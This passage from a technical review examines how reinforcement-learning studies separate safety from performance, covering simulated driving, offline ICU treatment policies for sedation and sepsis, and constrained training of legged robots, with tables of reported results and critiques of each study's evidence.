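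The car then filters its actions level by level, as in lexicographic Q-learning, and picks at random from those left. It also uses the same filter when it updates its value estimates during training.

### Results at unfamiliar intersections

Abouelazm and colleagues ran their tests in the CARLA simulator at intersections without traffic lights or priority signs, where drivers have to work out who goes first. They trained the cars at several intersections with randomly placed traffic and obstacles and tested them at three others. They used three seeds for each method, ran each trained policy three times, and varied the number of vehicles from half the simulation's maximum to the maximum.

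They compared the ranking with three alternatives. The first learned from a weighted sum of the same five objectives. The second used the same sum but had as many output branches as the ranked network, to check whether a bigger network was enough to explain any improvement. The third learned a separate value for each objective and chose the action with the best average. The table shows the percentage of trips that ended in a collision, and the success rate in full traffic.

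| Method | Collisions, half traffic | Collisions, three-quarters | Collisions, full traffic | Success, full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8 | 47.2 | 53.8 | 43.4 |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 27.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Separate values, then averaged | 40.3 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 39.1 |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 | 45.5 |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 63.7 |
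| Ranking, tolerance 0.2, no filter in training | 13.6 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 61.2 |

In full traffic, the ranking with a tolerance of 0.2 collided on 35.3 per cent of trips, compared with 53.8 per cent for the weighted sum. It also succeeded more often (63.7 against 43.4 per cent) and left the road less often (0.7 against 2.6 per cent). The standard deviation of the collision rate was 16 percentage points for the weighted sum and 4.5 for the ranking. With this much variation and only three seeds, the size of the improvement is uncertain, although it appears at all three traffic levels.

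None of these cars is close to roadworthy. The version with the fewest collisions still crashed on a third of its trips in full traffic and about a seventh in half traffic.

### Which part of the method helped?

Separating the objectives did not by itself reduce collisions. The car that learned five separate values and averaged them collided more often than the weighted-sum car at every traffic level. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which lets a gain in comfort or progress make up for a loss in safety. The weights may explain much of the difference, because an average counts comfort as much as safety, while the weighted sum gave more weight to higher-ranked objectives.

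The ranking's results also depended on its tolerance. At 0.4, the collision rate in full traffic was 51.2 per cent, slightly lower than with the ordinary weighted sum and slightly higher than with the larger network trained on the same sum. Nearly all of the improvement in full traffic came from tightening the tolerance to 0.2. The weighted-sum cars were not adjusted in a comparable way, since both used a single set of weights from the group's earlier work. A heavier weight on safety might have closed part of the gap, as it did in some of the game tasks in HASARD.

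Abouelazm and colleagues also tried two more cautious ways of comparing actions, both with a tolerance of 0.4. One used only the average of the worst outcomes, and the collision rate in full traffic rose to 73.8 per cent. The other combined the average outcome with its variance, and the rate was 61.6 per cent. They argue that a single statistic discards too much of the distribution, but this explanation is hard to accept because their own formula reduces to an average. The worst outcomes are rare and therefore hard to estimate, which could explain the first result. A tolerance of 0.4 may also be looser on one measure than on another.

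Filtering actions during training slightly increased collisions but also increased success in the two denser traffic settings. Without the filter, about 4 per cent of trips in full traffic ended without success, a collision or the car leaving the road, presumably because the car ran out of time. Almost no trips ended this way with the filter, so filtering during training seems to have made the car more decisive rather than safer.

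Another variant gave risk and lane keeping equal priority. In full traffic, its collision rate was 34.3 per cent and its success rate 64.2 per cent, almost the same as with the strict ranking. The order of the middle objectives apparently mattered little here.

### A safe-distance filter on the highway

A designer can also leave the most important safety decisions to a fixed rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a car to choose between speeding up, slowing down, holding its speed and changing lanes, and blocked choices that would leave too small a gap to another vehicle. The gap must be large enough for the car to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.125 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 1.25 m before it starts braking and 8.33 m while braking,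 or about 9.6 m in total. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 5.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, it travels 2.5 m before stopping, so the gap must be at least 7.1 m.

The system contains up to 11 networks, each trained on a different set of actions. When the filter rejects one network's choice, another network that lacks the rejected action proposes an alternative. The reward also depends on safety, because the car earns points for speed only while it keeps safe distances. The method therefore combines a hand-written rule with a scalar reward, and the networks learn no separate safety objective.

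Yan and colleagues compared it with a weighted sum of speed and collision penalties, a multiplier method, and an older filter that tries actions from best to worst until it finds a safe one. The table shows the percentage of test trips without a collision. In the last three rows, cars in the next lane sometimes cut in when the trained car came close.

| Test | Weighted sum | Multiplier | Older filter | New method |
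|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Two lanes, cars cutting in | 5.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 92.9 |
| Merging, cars cutting in | 62.0 | 48.7 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| Exiting, cars cutting in | 27.5 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 92.7 |

The multiplier method was safer than the weighted sum in three tests and less safe in the other three. The weighted sum is also a weak baseline on the two-lane road, where its car crashed on more than 90 per cent of trips in ordinary traffic, so either its weights were wrong or its training failed. Both filters did at least as well as the two learned approaches in every test, so the clearest benefit came from the distance rule.

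In separate tests on a three-lane road, the new method had no collisions in normal traffic and collided on 13.4 per cent of trips when other cars cut in. The collision-free result came under mild conditions. The trained car could drive at no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h), other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, and each trip lasted at most 40 seconds. The simulator supplied the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so the car did not have to detect anything with its own sensors. At 30 m/s, a more typical highway speed, the car would take about 79 m to stop with the same brakes, which is farther than its 50 m perception range.

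The higher collision rate probably arose because the rule guards against sudden braking but cannot stop another driver from pulling into the space ahead. When the trained car came close, an aggressive driver had a one-in-nine chance of cutting in and a cautious driver had a one-in-27 chance. Each driver could cut in only once per trip.

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, had already compared a similar restriction on actions with weighted rewards and multiplier methods, using a traffic simulator and recordings of real highway traffic. According to Yan and colleagues, restricting the actions worked best there too. Yan and colleagues' own distance rule is fixed, however, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, argue that fixed filters cause early braking and excessive yielding at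 intersections. They propose a filter that is stricter when the learned policy is less certain, also tested only in simulation.

Li, Yu and colleagues also suggest that cost limits can work poorly in traffic because, near the limit, the car may receive too little information about which actions are unsafe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) warns that if leaving the road costs less than a collision, the car may learn to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles. The paper therefore assigns the same cost of 10 to collisions, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side. This removes the incentive to leave the road but treats all three events as equally serious.

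### Splitting up an existing reward

In *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues tested separation more directly by splitting a driving simulator's single reward into its terms and training the same algorithm on both forms. The original simulator, DeepDrive Zero, is a simple one that adds up terms for distance, arrival, collisions, lane violations and the smoothness of the ride. Their version, MO-DeepDrive Zero, reports each term separately.

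The two forms of training gave nearly the same results when the cars were judged by a weighted sum, both on an empty road and with a bicycle in the way. This is expected, since adding up a vector reward with fixed weights still gives a weighted sum.

The vector reward did help when the overall score was nonlinear, with penalties for harsh driving that grew faster than the harshness. The scalar version applied the scoring formula at every step, while the vector version applied it to running totals, so the two had different goals. For example, when the formula squares jolts, ten jolts of size 1 give a penalty of 10 if each is squared and 100 if their total is squared. In the bicycle task, the formula also penalised standing still. The scalar-trained car learned to drive away from both the bicycle and its destination, while the vector-trained car learned steadily.

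Ajridi and colleagues report these overall scores but not collision rates, so their results do not show whether the vector-trained car was safer. The weighted sum in the bicycle task also gave collisions and arrival the same weight. Neither version learned to drive properly at an intersection with two learning cars. Another algorithm produced a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the car barely moved under the policy that gave the smoothest ride.

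Separate objectives can also be combined later in training. In *EvaDrive*, Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Xiaomi's electric vehicle division, trained a planner that scores each possible path on several objectives and uses the paths on the Pareto front to propose better ones. They call the approach "scalarization-free", but the training step combines the objectives with fixed weights. When they tried to let the system learn the weights, it shifted them towards whatever made its training loss easier to reduce.

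On a benchmark built from recorded driving, adding the multi-objective reward raised the planner's score from 88.1 to 91.7 out of 100. The version without it had learned by imitating human drivers, so the comparison is between having a reward and having none. Selecting paths from the Pareto front, a closer test of separating safety from performance, added only 0.5 points. Changing the weights could make the same system drive conservatively or aggressively. The aggressive version made more progress, and both versions avoided at-fault collisions in 98.9 per cent of scenes. In a harder test in CARLA, where other traffic could react, the aggressive version completed 40 per cent of its routes successfully.

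### Real cars

No published road test appears to involve a car trained with safety as a separate objective, and no driverless-car company seems to have publicly described training one this way. Companies reveal little about the rewards they use in training, so some may do it privately. Wen, Duan and colleagues wrote in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) that reinforcement learning was rarely used on real vehicles because its behaviour was hard to explain and came with no guarantee of safety in new situations. They tested their own constrained method only in simulation.

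At least one commercial service has since adopted reinforcement learning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving system in a simulator, where it receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions". The company does not say whether it combines these into a single number, or whether it gives safety its own limit or priority.

Waymo does separate safety from performance once the car is on the road. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer of onboard software that checks every path the driving system proposes and blocks any that breaks a physical limit or a traffic law, or risks a collision. Waymo's layer resembles the highway filter, but it also uses AI.

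The idea of separating safety from performance is about as old as the use of modern reinforcement learning for driving. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye considered how large an accident penalty would have to be to ensure accident-free driving, and chose instead to place the hard safety constraints outside the learned part of the system. The learned policy decides what the car should try to do, such as which lane to aim for, and a planner that does not use learning finds a path that meets the constraints.

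By late 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. These results cannot show whether safety should be a separate objective in training, because the company also credits its sensors, detailed maps and simulator, and has not published a comparison with the validation layer switched off.

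## Hospital treatment

A hospital cannot let a system learn by trying out doses on real patients, as it could on simulated ones. Medical researchers therefore mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which the system learns only from records of past treatment. Much of this work uses MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of anonymised intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston.

### Judging a policy from old records

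The records contain only the outcomes of the treatments patients received, so researchers have to estimate how well a new policy would do. One method gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy. Suppose clinicians gave a drug to one in ten patients in a certain state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who received the drug counts ten times. If the policy makes five such choices in a row, a patient whose treatment matched all five counts 100,000 times, so the estimate may depend on a few patients.

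Other methods train a model to predict how patients respond, and use it to score the policy or simulate its effects. These predictions are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and a new policy often differs from clinicians' practice by recommending those treatments.

Clinicians also react to things the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks. If they give a strong drug mainly to patients who seem close to death, the drug will appear to cause deaths. This problem is called confounding, and collecting more records of the same kind does not solve it.

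*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. In 45 of them, the researchers evaluated their policies only on historical data.

### Pain relief with and without survival

Too little pain relief leaves intensive-care patients suffering, and too much can kill them. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, studied this trade-off using records of 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults. Their system recommends hourly doses of opioids, benzodiazepines and two other sedatives, propofol and dexmedetomidine. It receives vital signs, laboratory results and pain reports, but no diagnoses. The reward in hour $t$ is

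$$r_t = -\,w_p\,\frac{p_t}{T\,p_{\max}} \;-\; w_m\,D_t$$

where $p_t$ is the reported pain, $p_{\max}$ the top of the pain scale and $T$ the length of the stay in hours. $D_t$ is 1 in the final hour if the patient died by 30 days after discharge, and 0 otherwise.

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained one policy on pain alone, with $w_m = 0$, and another on pain and mortality, with $w_m$ ten times $w_p$. Training also rewarded both policies for staying close to the doses clinicians had given.

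To judge the policies, the researchers compared the recommended doses with the recorded ones in the fifth of stays they had kept out of training. The agreement score for a stay is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{4T}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_{t}\frac{|\,a_{t,k} - \hat{a}_{t,k}\,|}{a_k^{\max}}$$

Here $a_{t,k}$ is the clinicians' dose of drug $k$ in hour $t$, $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the policy's dose, and $a_k^{\max}$ is the largest dose on record. If the opioid doses differ by 20 per cent of the maximum in every hour and the other three drugs match, the score is 0.95.

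Patients whose treatment was closer to the pain-only policy reported less pain but died more often. The rank correlation between agreement with the policy and mortality was 0.119. Patients whose treatment was closer to the joint policy died less often, with a correlation of −0.316. They also reported less pain, and this association was stronger than for the pain-only policy.

The link between agreement with the joint policy and low mortality does not by itself show that following the policy would save lives, because it could appear even if the doses made no difference. Suppose 5 per cent of fit patients and 30 per cent of frail patients die, whatever drugs they receive. If a policy agrees with clinicians about fit patients and disagrees about frail ones, high agreement will go with low mortality.

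In the study, clinicians agreed less with the joint policy and more with the pain-only policy when patients had more additional illnesses. Such patients are generally more likely to die, so this alone could explain the direction of both correlations. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this problem and describe their results as preliminary associations.

The doses give some reason to prefer the joint policy. For patients with more illnesses, the pain-only policy raised opioid doses and restricted propofol. The joint policy gave these patients less opioid and relied more on propofol, an approach that Romero-Hernández and Camara consider closer to clinical guidelines for fragile patients.

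Even if the joint policy is safer, the study does not support keeping safety separate from performance, because this policy also maximised a weighted sum. The study compares leaving safety out of the objective with including it as a weighted term, and it illustrates the danger of omitting an outcome.

The weight of 10 also permits more risk than it may seem to. Without discounting, the joint policy would accept an extra 1 per cent chance of death to lower average pain by a tenth of the scale. Discounting at 0.99 per hour weakens the penalty further, so that on the first day, a death at the end of a ten-day stay counts for only about 2.4 times as much as constant maximum pain. The researchers chose the weight partly by how well the trained networks fitted held-out data, which does not measure whether the risk is acceptable.

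### Doing at least as well as the clinicians

A hospital may find it hard to say how many deaths or side effects a policy may cause, but it can ask that a new policy do no worse than its current staff. Satija, Thomas and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, a paper from 2021, turned this into a requirement on every objective at once:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(V_k^{\pi} > V_k^{b} - \zeta \ \text{ for every objective } k\big) > 1 - \delta$$

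$V_k^{b}$ is the clinicians' expected return on objective $k$, $\zeta$ is a small margin, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The method selects the qualifying policy with the highest weighted sum. The weights therefore determine what to improve, but a gain on one objective cannot offset a loss larger than $\zeta$ on another.

Satija and colleagues developed two versions. The first lets the policy depart from the clinicians' choices only where there are enough records to judge the effect and the change looks no worse on any objective. The second reweights the patients in a separate set of records to estimate the policy's return on each objective. It rejects the policy if any estimate, minus an allowance for error, falls below the clinicians' return.

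They first tested both versions on 100 random grids, where an agent had to reach a goal quickly and avoid pits. Both stayed below the accepted failure rate of 10 per cent, even with only 10 recorded journeys, although loosening the first version's restrictions made it fail more often. An ordinary weighted sum often did worse than the original policy on at least one objective, however much data it had. But the comparison put the weighted sum at a disadvantage, because each weight was either 0 or 1 and most settings left one objective out.

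The second test used records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) had found that an earlier system recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment. Satija and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a second objective, which deducted 10 points for any treatment seen fewer than 10 times in the training records for patients in a similar state. The table shows estimated scores for the first version of the method. Higher survival scores and lower rare-treatment scores are better.

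| Weights (survival, avoiding rare treatment) | Policy | Survival | Rare treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| 1, 0 | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| 1, 0 | No worse than clinicians | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1, 1 | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1 | No worse than clinicians | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | Weighted sum | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| 0, 1 | No worse than clinicians | 76.1 | 0.1 |

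When one objective had zero weight, the weighted sum did worse than the clinicians on that objective, and the separate requirements prevented this. With equal weights, the weighted sum beat the clinicians on both objectives and did about as well as the new method. Satija and colleagues call this a rare case and say such weights are generally hard to find. But this was the only setting in the table that gave weight to both objectives, so the sepsis test shows that the method protects against bad weights but doesn't show that it improves on good ones.

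The survival scores should also be read with caution. They range from −100 if every patient dies to 100 if every patient survives, so an estimate of 97.7 would mean that almost no patients died. A score that high probably reflects the estimation method more than the treatment.

The policies also differed in how often they recommended vasopressors. Satija and colleagues grouped patients into 750 states, and clinicians most often gave no vasopressors in 722 of them. The policy trained only on survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 states, while the new method with equal weights recommended them in 93. The paper gives no count for the weighted sum with equal weights. How rarely clinicians give a treatment is also a poor measure of harm, since a rare treatment may be right for some patients.

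The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the idea behind it. For the first version, the possible shortfall on each objective is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the policy may depart from the clinicians and $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the smallest value in the grid tests with fixed settings, the shortfall could be 100 points. A policy could meet this bound even if its survival score fell from 65 to −35. The measured results were much better than this worst case.

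### Limits on oxygen and urine output

Later work on sepsis set limits on patients' physical condition. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that rises as organ failure falls, as measured by SOFA, a standard score that is higher for sicker patients. Separate costs apply when oxygen saturation drops below 92 per cent or urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. The researchers wanted explicit limits because a good overall score can hide a dangerous value in one organ.

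Their method also has a constraint, called the "guardian", that keeps the policy close to combinations of patient condition and treatment found in the records. They trained it on 18,923 stays and compared policies with and without each part.

| Policy | Estimated mortality | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6.3% | – |
| Reward only | No estimate | Almost none |
| Reward and physical limits | No estimate | Almost none |
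| Reward and guardian | 2.3% | 57% |
| Reward, guardian and physical limits | 1.4% | 55% |

The full method reduced estimated mortality by 78 per cent, but the guardian alone accounted for about four fifths of that reduction. Adding the limits lowered estimated mortality from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent, with standard deviations of about 0.5 percentage points over five seeds.

Yan and colleagues also counted how often oxygen or urine output fell below the limits. Without the guardian, the reward-only policy had more unsafe states than standard care, and adding the limits reduced them. The guardian alone also reduced them. Using both gave the largest reduction for urine output and the second largest for oxygen.

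These counts come from a model of patients, so they are only as reliable as the model. The policy with limits but no guardian looked safer than standard care, yet its doses almost never resembled those clinicians had given. Its vasopressor dose also changed about 12 times as much over time as under standard care. A cost limit offers little protection when the model has no data on comparable patients from which to predict the cost.

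Yan and colleagues do not list a learner with a fixed penalty for low oxygen or low urine output among the methods they compared, so their study cannot show whether a limit works better than a penalty.

### Lactate and patients who differ

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates 770 sepsis patients, each based on one real patient's records. The reward combines a version of the SOFA score with a penalty for vasopressors. The cost counts how many of three warning signs are present at each decision: a high vasopressor dose, oxygen saturation of 88 per cent or less, and blood lactate of at least 4 millimoles per litre. Lactate tends to build up when tissues receive too little oxygen. The constrained methods had to keep the average cost at or below 0.1 per decision.

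The simulators allow an unusual test of whether a limit that holds in training also holds for a new patient. Wang and colleagues trained each policy on a model of the test patient, of similar patients, or of the whole population, then ran it on the test patient's model. The table gives the average number of hours, out of 96, that lactate was at or above 4, for 70 patients with evenly spaced decisions. TRPO is an algorithm related to PPO.

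| Model used in training | PPO | PPO with multiplier | TRPO | TRPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same patient | 8.6 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Similar patients | 10.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| All patients | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

The multiplier cut the hours of high lactate by more than 60 per cent when the system had trained on the patient's own model. Otherwise it made little difference, and with TRPO the average was slightly worse. This is probably because a policy can meet its limit for an average patient and still exceed it for a real patient who responds differently.

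Only the last row resembles what a hospital could do for a newly arrived patient, because the patient's own model uses the whole record of the stay, and finding the group of similar patients also requires that model. Even the large differences in the first row are uncertain, since each policy comes from one seed and the standard deviations between patients range from about 12 to 28 hours.

The reward omits lactate, so for lactate this compares leaving safety out with handling it separately. Wang and colleagues did include a lactate penalty in the reward for a second set of simulated patients, who had dangerously low blood pressure. One learner with the penalty but no limit kept average lactate about as low as the constrained method did (2.0 against 1.9 when both trained on the patient's own model). But it had learned from treatment chosen by a constrained policy, so this result does not show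 what the penalty would achieve alone.

### Is lactate a good measure of harm?

Wang and colleagues chose lactate because lasting high levels are strongly associated with patients getting worse. Lactate also provides information that their version of the SOFA score lacks. Because it changes during treatment, it gives the system earlier feedback than death, which can be recorded only once per patient. In their main test, the policy with the lowest average SOFA score kept lactate below 4 for 90 per cent of the time, while a constrained policy with a somewhat worse score did so for 97 per cent.

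The right limit for lactate is much less clear. *MedGym* set it at 4 for sepsis and 2 for low blood pressure, while a companion paper by the same researchers, *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), set it at 8.5. One policy in the companion paper was 100 per cent safe by that standard, but its average lactate was 6.2, which would count as unsafe in *MedGym*.

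A policy may also lower lactate without helping the patient. In *MedGym*'s starting equations, intravenous fluid lowers lactate and improves both oxygen and urine output. In a real patient, too much fluid can collect in the lungs and make breathing harder, but neither the reward nor the cost directly penalises giving too much. A learned correction to the equations may capture some of this harm, and the simulator caps the dose. Even so, a policy could stay within its lactate limit by giving more fluid than a doctor would consider safe.

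Lactate can rise for other reasons, including liver disease and some drugs. It is a useful warning sign, but a policy that keeps it low has not been shown to prevent deaths or lasting injury. A cost limit applies only to what the cost function measures, as with the delivery vehicle's bumper sensor.

### How the timing of decisions affects safety

Doctors may change a dose twice in ten minutes and then leave it alone for hours. Most researchers replace this irregular timing with fixed intervals, because standard algorithms are designed for them. In the review by Frost and colleagues, 43 of the 50 studies used data prepared this way.

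Frost and colleagues examined the effect of grouping data into fixed time intervals, using records of 12,238 intensive-care patients who received insulin through a drip. Suppose a nurse measures high blood glucose at 13:40 and raises the insulin dose at 13:54. With four-hour intervals starting at noon, a common method pairs the new dose with the average glucose from 8:00 to 12:00. The high reading at 13:40 then looks like a result of the extra insulin instead of the reason for it. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the reading and the dose change that followed it fell within the same interval, where this reversal occurs. Averaging also hid many dangerously high or low readings.

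To find out whether this matters for patients, they ran a trial on 30 simulated people with type 1 diabetes. They adapted a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. The time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. They trained three algorithms on the original timings and on versions with a decision every 10 minutes, 2 hours or 4 hours, with 50 seeds for each combination. They then tested the policies on six patients kept out of training.

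The two algorithms that try to improve on past treatment did best when trained on data with the original timings. Policies trained on four-hour data scored up to 60 per cent lower, and all of them did worse than the policy that had produced the data. Only training on the original timings consistently increased the time patients spent in a healthy glucose range and reduced how many episodes ended early because of extreme glucose levels. The reward was defined the same way throughout, so data preparation alone changed how safe the policies were.

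Ten-minute data cause a different problem, because a system built to revise its choice every ten minutes may choose a dose that is harmful if left running for two hours.

The usual checks on historical data did not reveal the harm caused by the longer intervals. Frost and colleagues' estimates from the same two-hour or four-hour data were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results the policies achieved, while estimates from the original and ten-minute data were reasonably accurate. The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals, where the gaps between decisions aren't random because doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

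Fixed time steps can also hide breaches of a safety limit. Yan, Shen and colleagues used four-hour steps for their sepsis patients. If oxygen saturation is 94 per cent for three hours and 86 per cent for one, the four-hour average is 92 per cent, which meets their limit.

In the companion paper to *MedGym*, timing mattered more than whether the method was constrained. The system could make at most eight treatment decisions for one simulated patient. The table shows how often lactate stayed within the limit of 8.5 from hour 20 onward.

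| Method | System chose when to act | Evenly spaced decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, with limit | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO, with limit | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC, no limit | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO, no limit | 3.2% | 0.2% |

A limit hardly helped when decisions were evenly spaced. With flexible timing, both constrained methods were almost always safe, while both unconstrained methods were usually unsafe. Wang and colleagues did not include a fixed penalty in this comparison either, and the test was narrow because it used a single simulated patient and such a high lactate limit.

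### Trials with patients

A prospective trial treats patients under the policy and records what happens, so researchers don't have to estimate the outcomes of treatments the patients never received. Three of the 50 studies reviewed by Frost and colleagues tested a policy this way, including one on insulin for diabetes. Insulin is better suited to such trials than most intensive-care treatments because blood glucose responds within hours and is easy to measure. A sepsis trial would have to follow many patients for weeks to detect a difference in deaths.

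A trial could also compare a fixed penalty with a cost limit. The sepsis studies with physical limits did not make this comparison. Researchers would first need to show from records or simulations that both resulting policies are safe enough to try. Frost and colleagues warn that inflated estimates could lead a hospital to test a policy that is worse than its current care.

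## Physical robots and industrial plants

Testing a trained policy on a walking robot is far less risky than testing one on a patient. Two research groups trained robots under explicit limits in simulation and then ran them in the real world. Recent studies of a lunar robot, a drone and several industrial plants used only simulation.

### Turning motor limits into costs

Each motor in a robot's leg has a range of angles, speeds and torques (turning forces) that it should stay within. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, turned each of these ranges into a cost. For a robot with $n$ joints, the torque cost at one step is

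$$c_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{torque of joint } i \text{ is out of range}\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If 3 of 12 joints are out of range, the cost is 0.25. The limit on the average cost was 0.025, so at most 2.5 per cent of joint readings could be out of range. Contact works in a similar way, with a cost of 1 whenever any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. Other constraints limit the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slides along the ground.

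With 11 constraints in place, the reward needed only three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. Kim and colleagues count between 6 and 14 reward terms in earlier walking controllers.

They trained the robots with a version of IPO, the barrier method that needs a starting policy within every limit. An untrained robot breaks many limits, so they loosen each one temporarily:

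$$d_{\text{now}} = \max\big(d,\ J_C + \alpha d\big)$$

Suppose the limit $d$ is 0.025, the current cost $J_C$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The temporary limit is then 0.5005, just above the current cost. The barrier is steep this close to the limit, so it pushes the cost down. The temporary limit falls with the cost until the original limit applies.

In simulation, seven robots weighing from 11 to 135 kg met all their limits. Between robots, the researchers changed only one reward weight and adjusted some limits to the robot's size. The method has its own settings to tune. When they made the barrier ten times weaker, or loosened the limits by ten times as much, a measure of unwanted body movement ended at about 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

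### Outdoor tests

Kim and colleagues then ran two of the robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, over stairs, slippery slopes, loose planks and piles of leaves. In about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data from Raibo, the average cost was 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all below the limit of 0.025.

The controller can meet these limits and still move joints outside the permitted angles. It makes 100 decisions a second, which over 25 minutes comes to 1.8 million readings for 12 joints. A cost of 0.007 would then mean about 12,600 readings outside the permitted angles. These violations matter less the further a joint can move past the permitted range without damage.

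The constrained network used information available only in the simulator, such as ground friction, so a second network learned to imitate it using the robot's own sensors. The second network, which controlled the robot outdoors, also stayed within the limits, even though it was never trained under them.

The recordings all come from a robot trained with constraints, so they cannot show whether well-chosen penalties would have protected the motors equally well. Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to save engineers the work of tuning rewards, rather than to make robots safer.

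### A robot trained without a reward

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) removed the reward and expressed the whole task as constraints. The robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from arbitrary starting poses. Each hip angle had to end within 0.001 radians of its target, and each knee position within 0.001 metres. The robot also had to finish level, without falling, touching the floor with its body or moving any hip joint faster than 2 radians per second. Each constraint had its own multiplier.

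This separates safety from performance but gives safety no priority. When the robot cannot meet every constraint exactly, the multipliers determine how far it misses each one. The table shows simulation results, averaged over ten runs, as the researchers added constraints one at a time.

| Constraints in training | Body touching floor | Highest joint speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Final pose and no falls | 0.5% | 3.0 |
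| As above, plus no floor contact | 0.1% | 8.9 |
| As above, plus joint speed | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| As above, plus finishing level | 0.6% | 1.7 |

Forbidding floor contact nearly tripled the highest joint speed, perhaps because the robot swung its legs to keep its body off the floor. Limiting joint speed then brought back some of the floor contact. Tightening one limit may therefore worsen another kind of harm that the designer has not limited.

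Ishihara and colleagues also compared their method with five hand-designed rewards, each combining a score for the robot's pose with a fixed penalty for falling. In simulation, none of the five got the robot fully upright, but the constrained version did, using only constraints on final pose and falling. The comparison measured whether the robot stood up, not how often it broke a safety limit. The researchers do not claim that every possible reward would fail.

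The policy trained with all the constraints was then run on the physical robot without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 starting poses, including nine difficult ones with extended knees. The paper does not report joint speeds or floor contacts for these trials, so the physical test is stronger evidence about task performance than about safety.

### When breaking a limit cancels a penalty

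*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) simulated a four-legged robot with an arm under lunar gravity. It had to walk to a target and hold the end of its arm at a given position and angle. The limits included 35 newton-metres of torque at the knee, 30 radians per second at the leg joints and a walking speed of 0.25 metres per second.

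The researchers enforced these limits with Constraints as Terminations, a method without multipliers that other groups have used for legged robots that navigate by sight or push objects. At each step, the size of the worst violation sets a probability $\delta$ that the robot stops earning reward for the rest of the episode. This probability was at most 25 per cent for the limits above and 100 per cent for falls, hard foot impacts and contact with any part of the body except the feet.

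The method can go wrong when the reward includes penalties, for example for using too much power. If the task reward at a step is $r^{+}$ and the penalty is $p$, the robot receives on average

$$(1-\delta)\,(r^{+} - p)$$

A violation therefore reduces the penalty as well as the task reward. Suppose the task reward is 1 per step, the power penalty is 3, and ten steps remain. A robot that stays within the limits scores −20, while one that falls over immediately has $\delta = 1$ and scores 0, so training favours falling.

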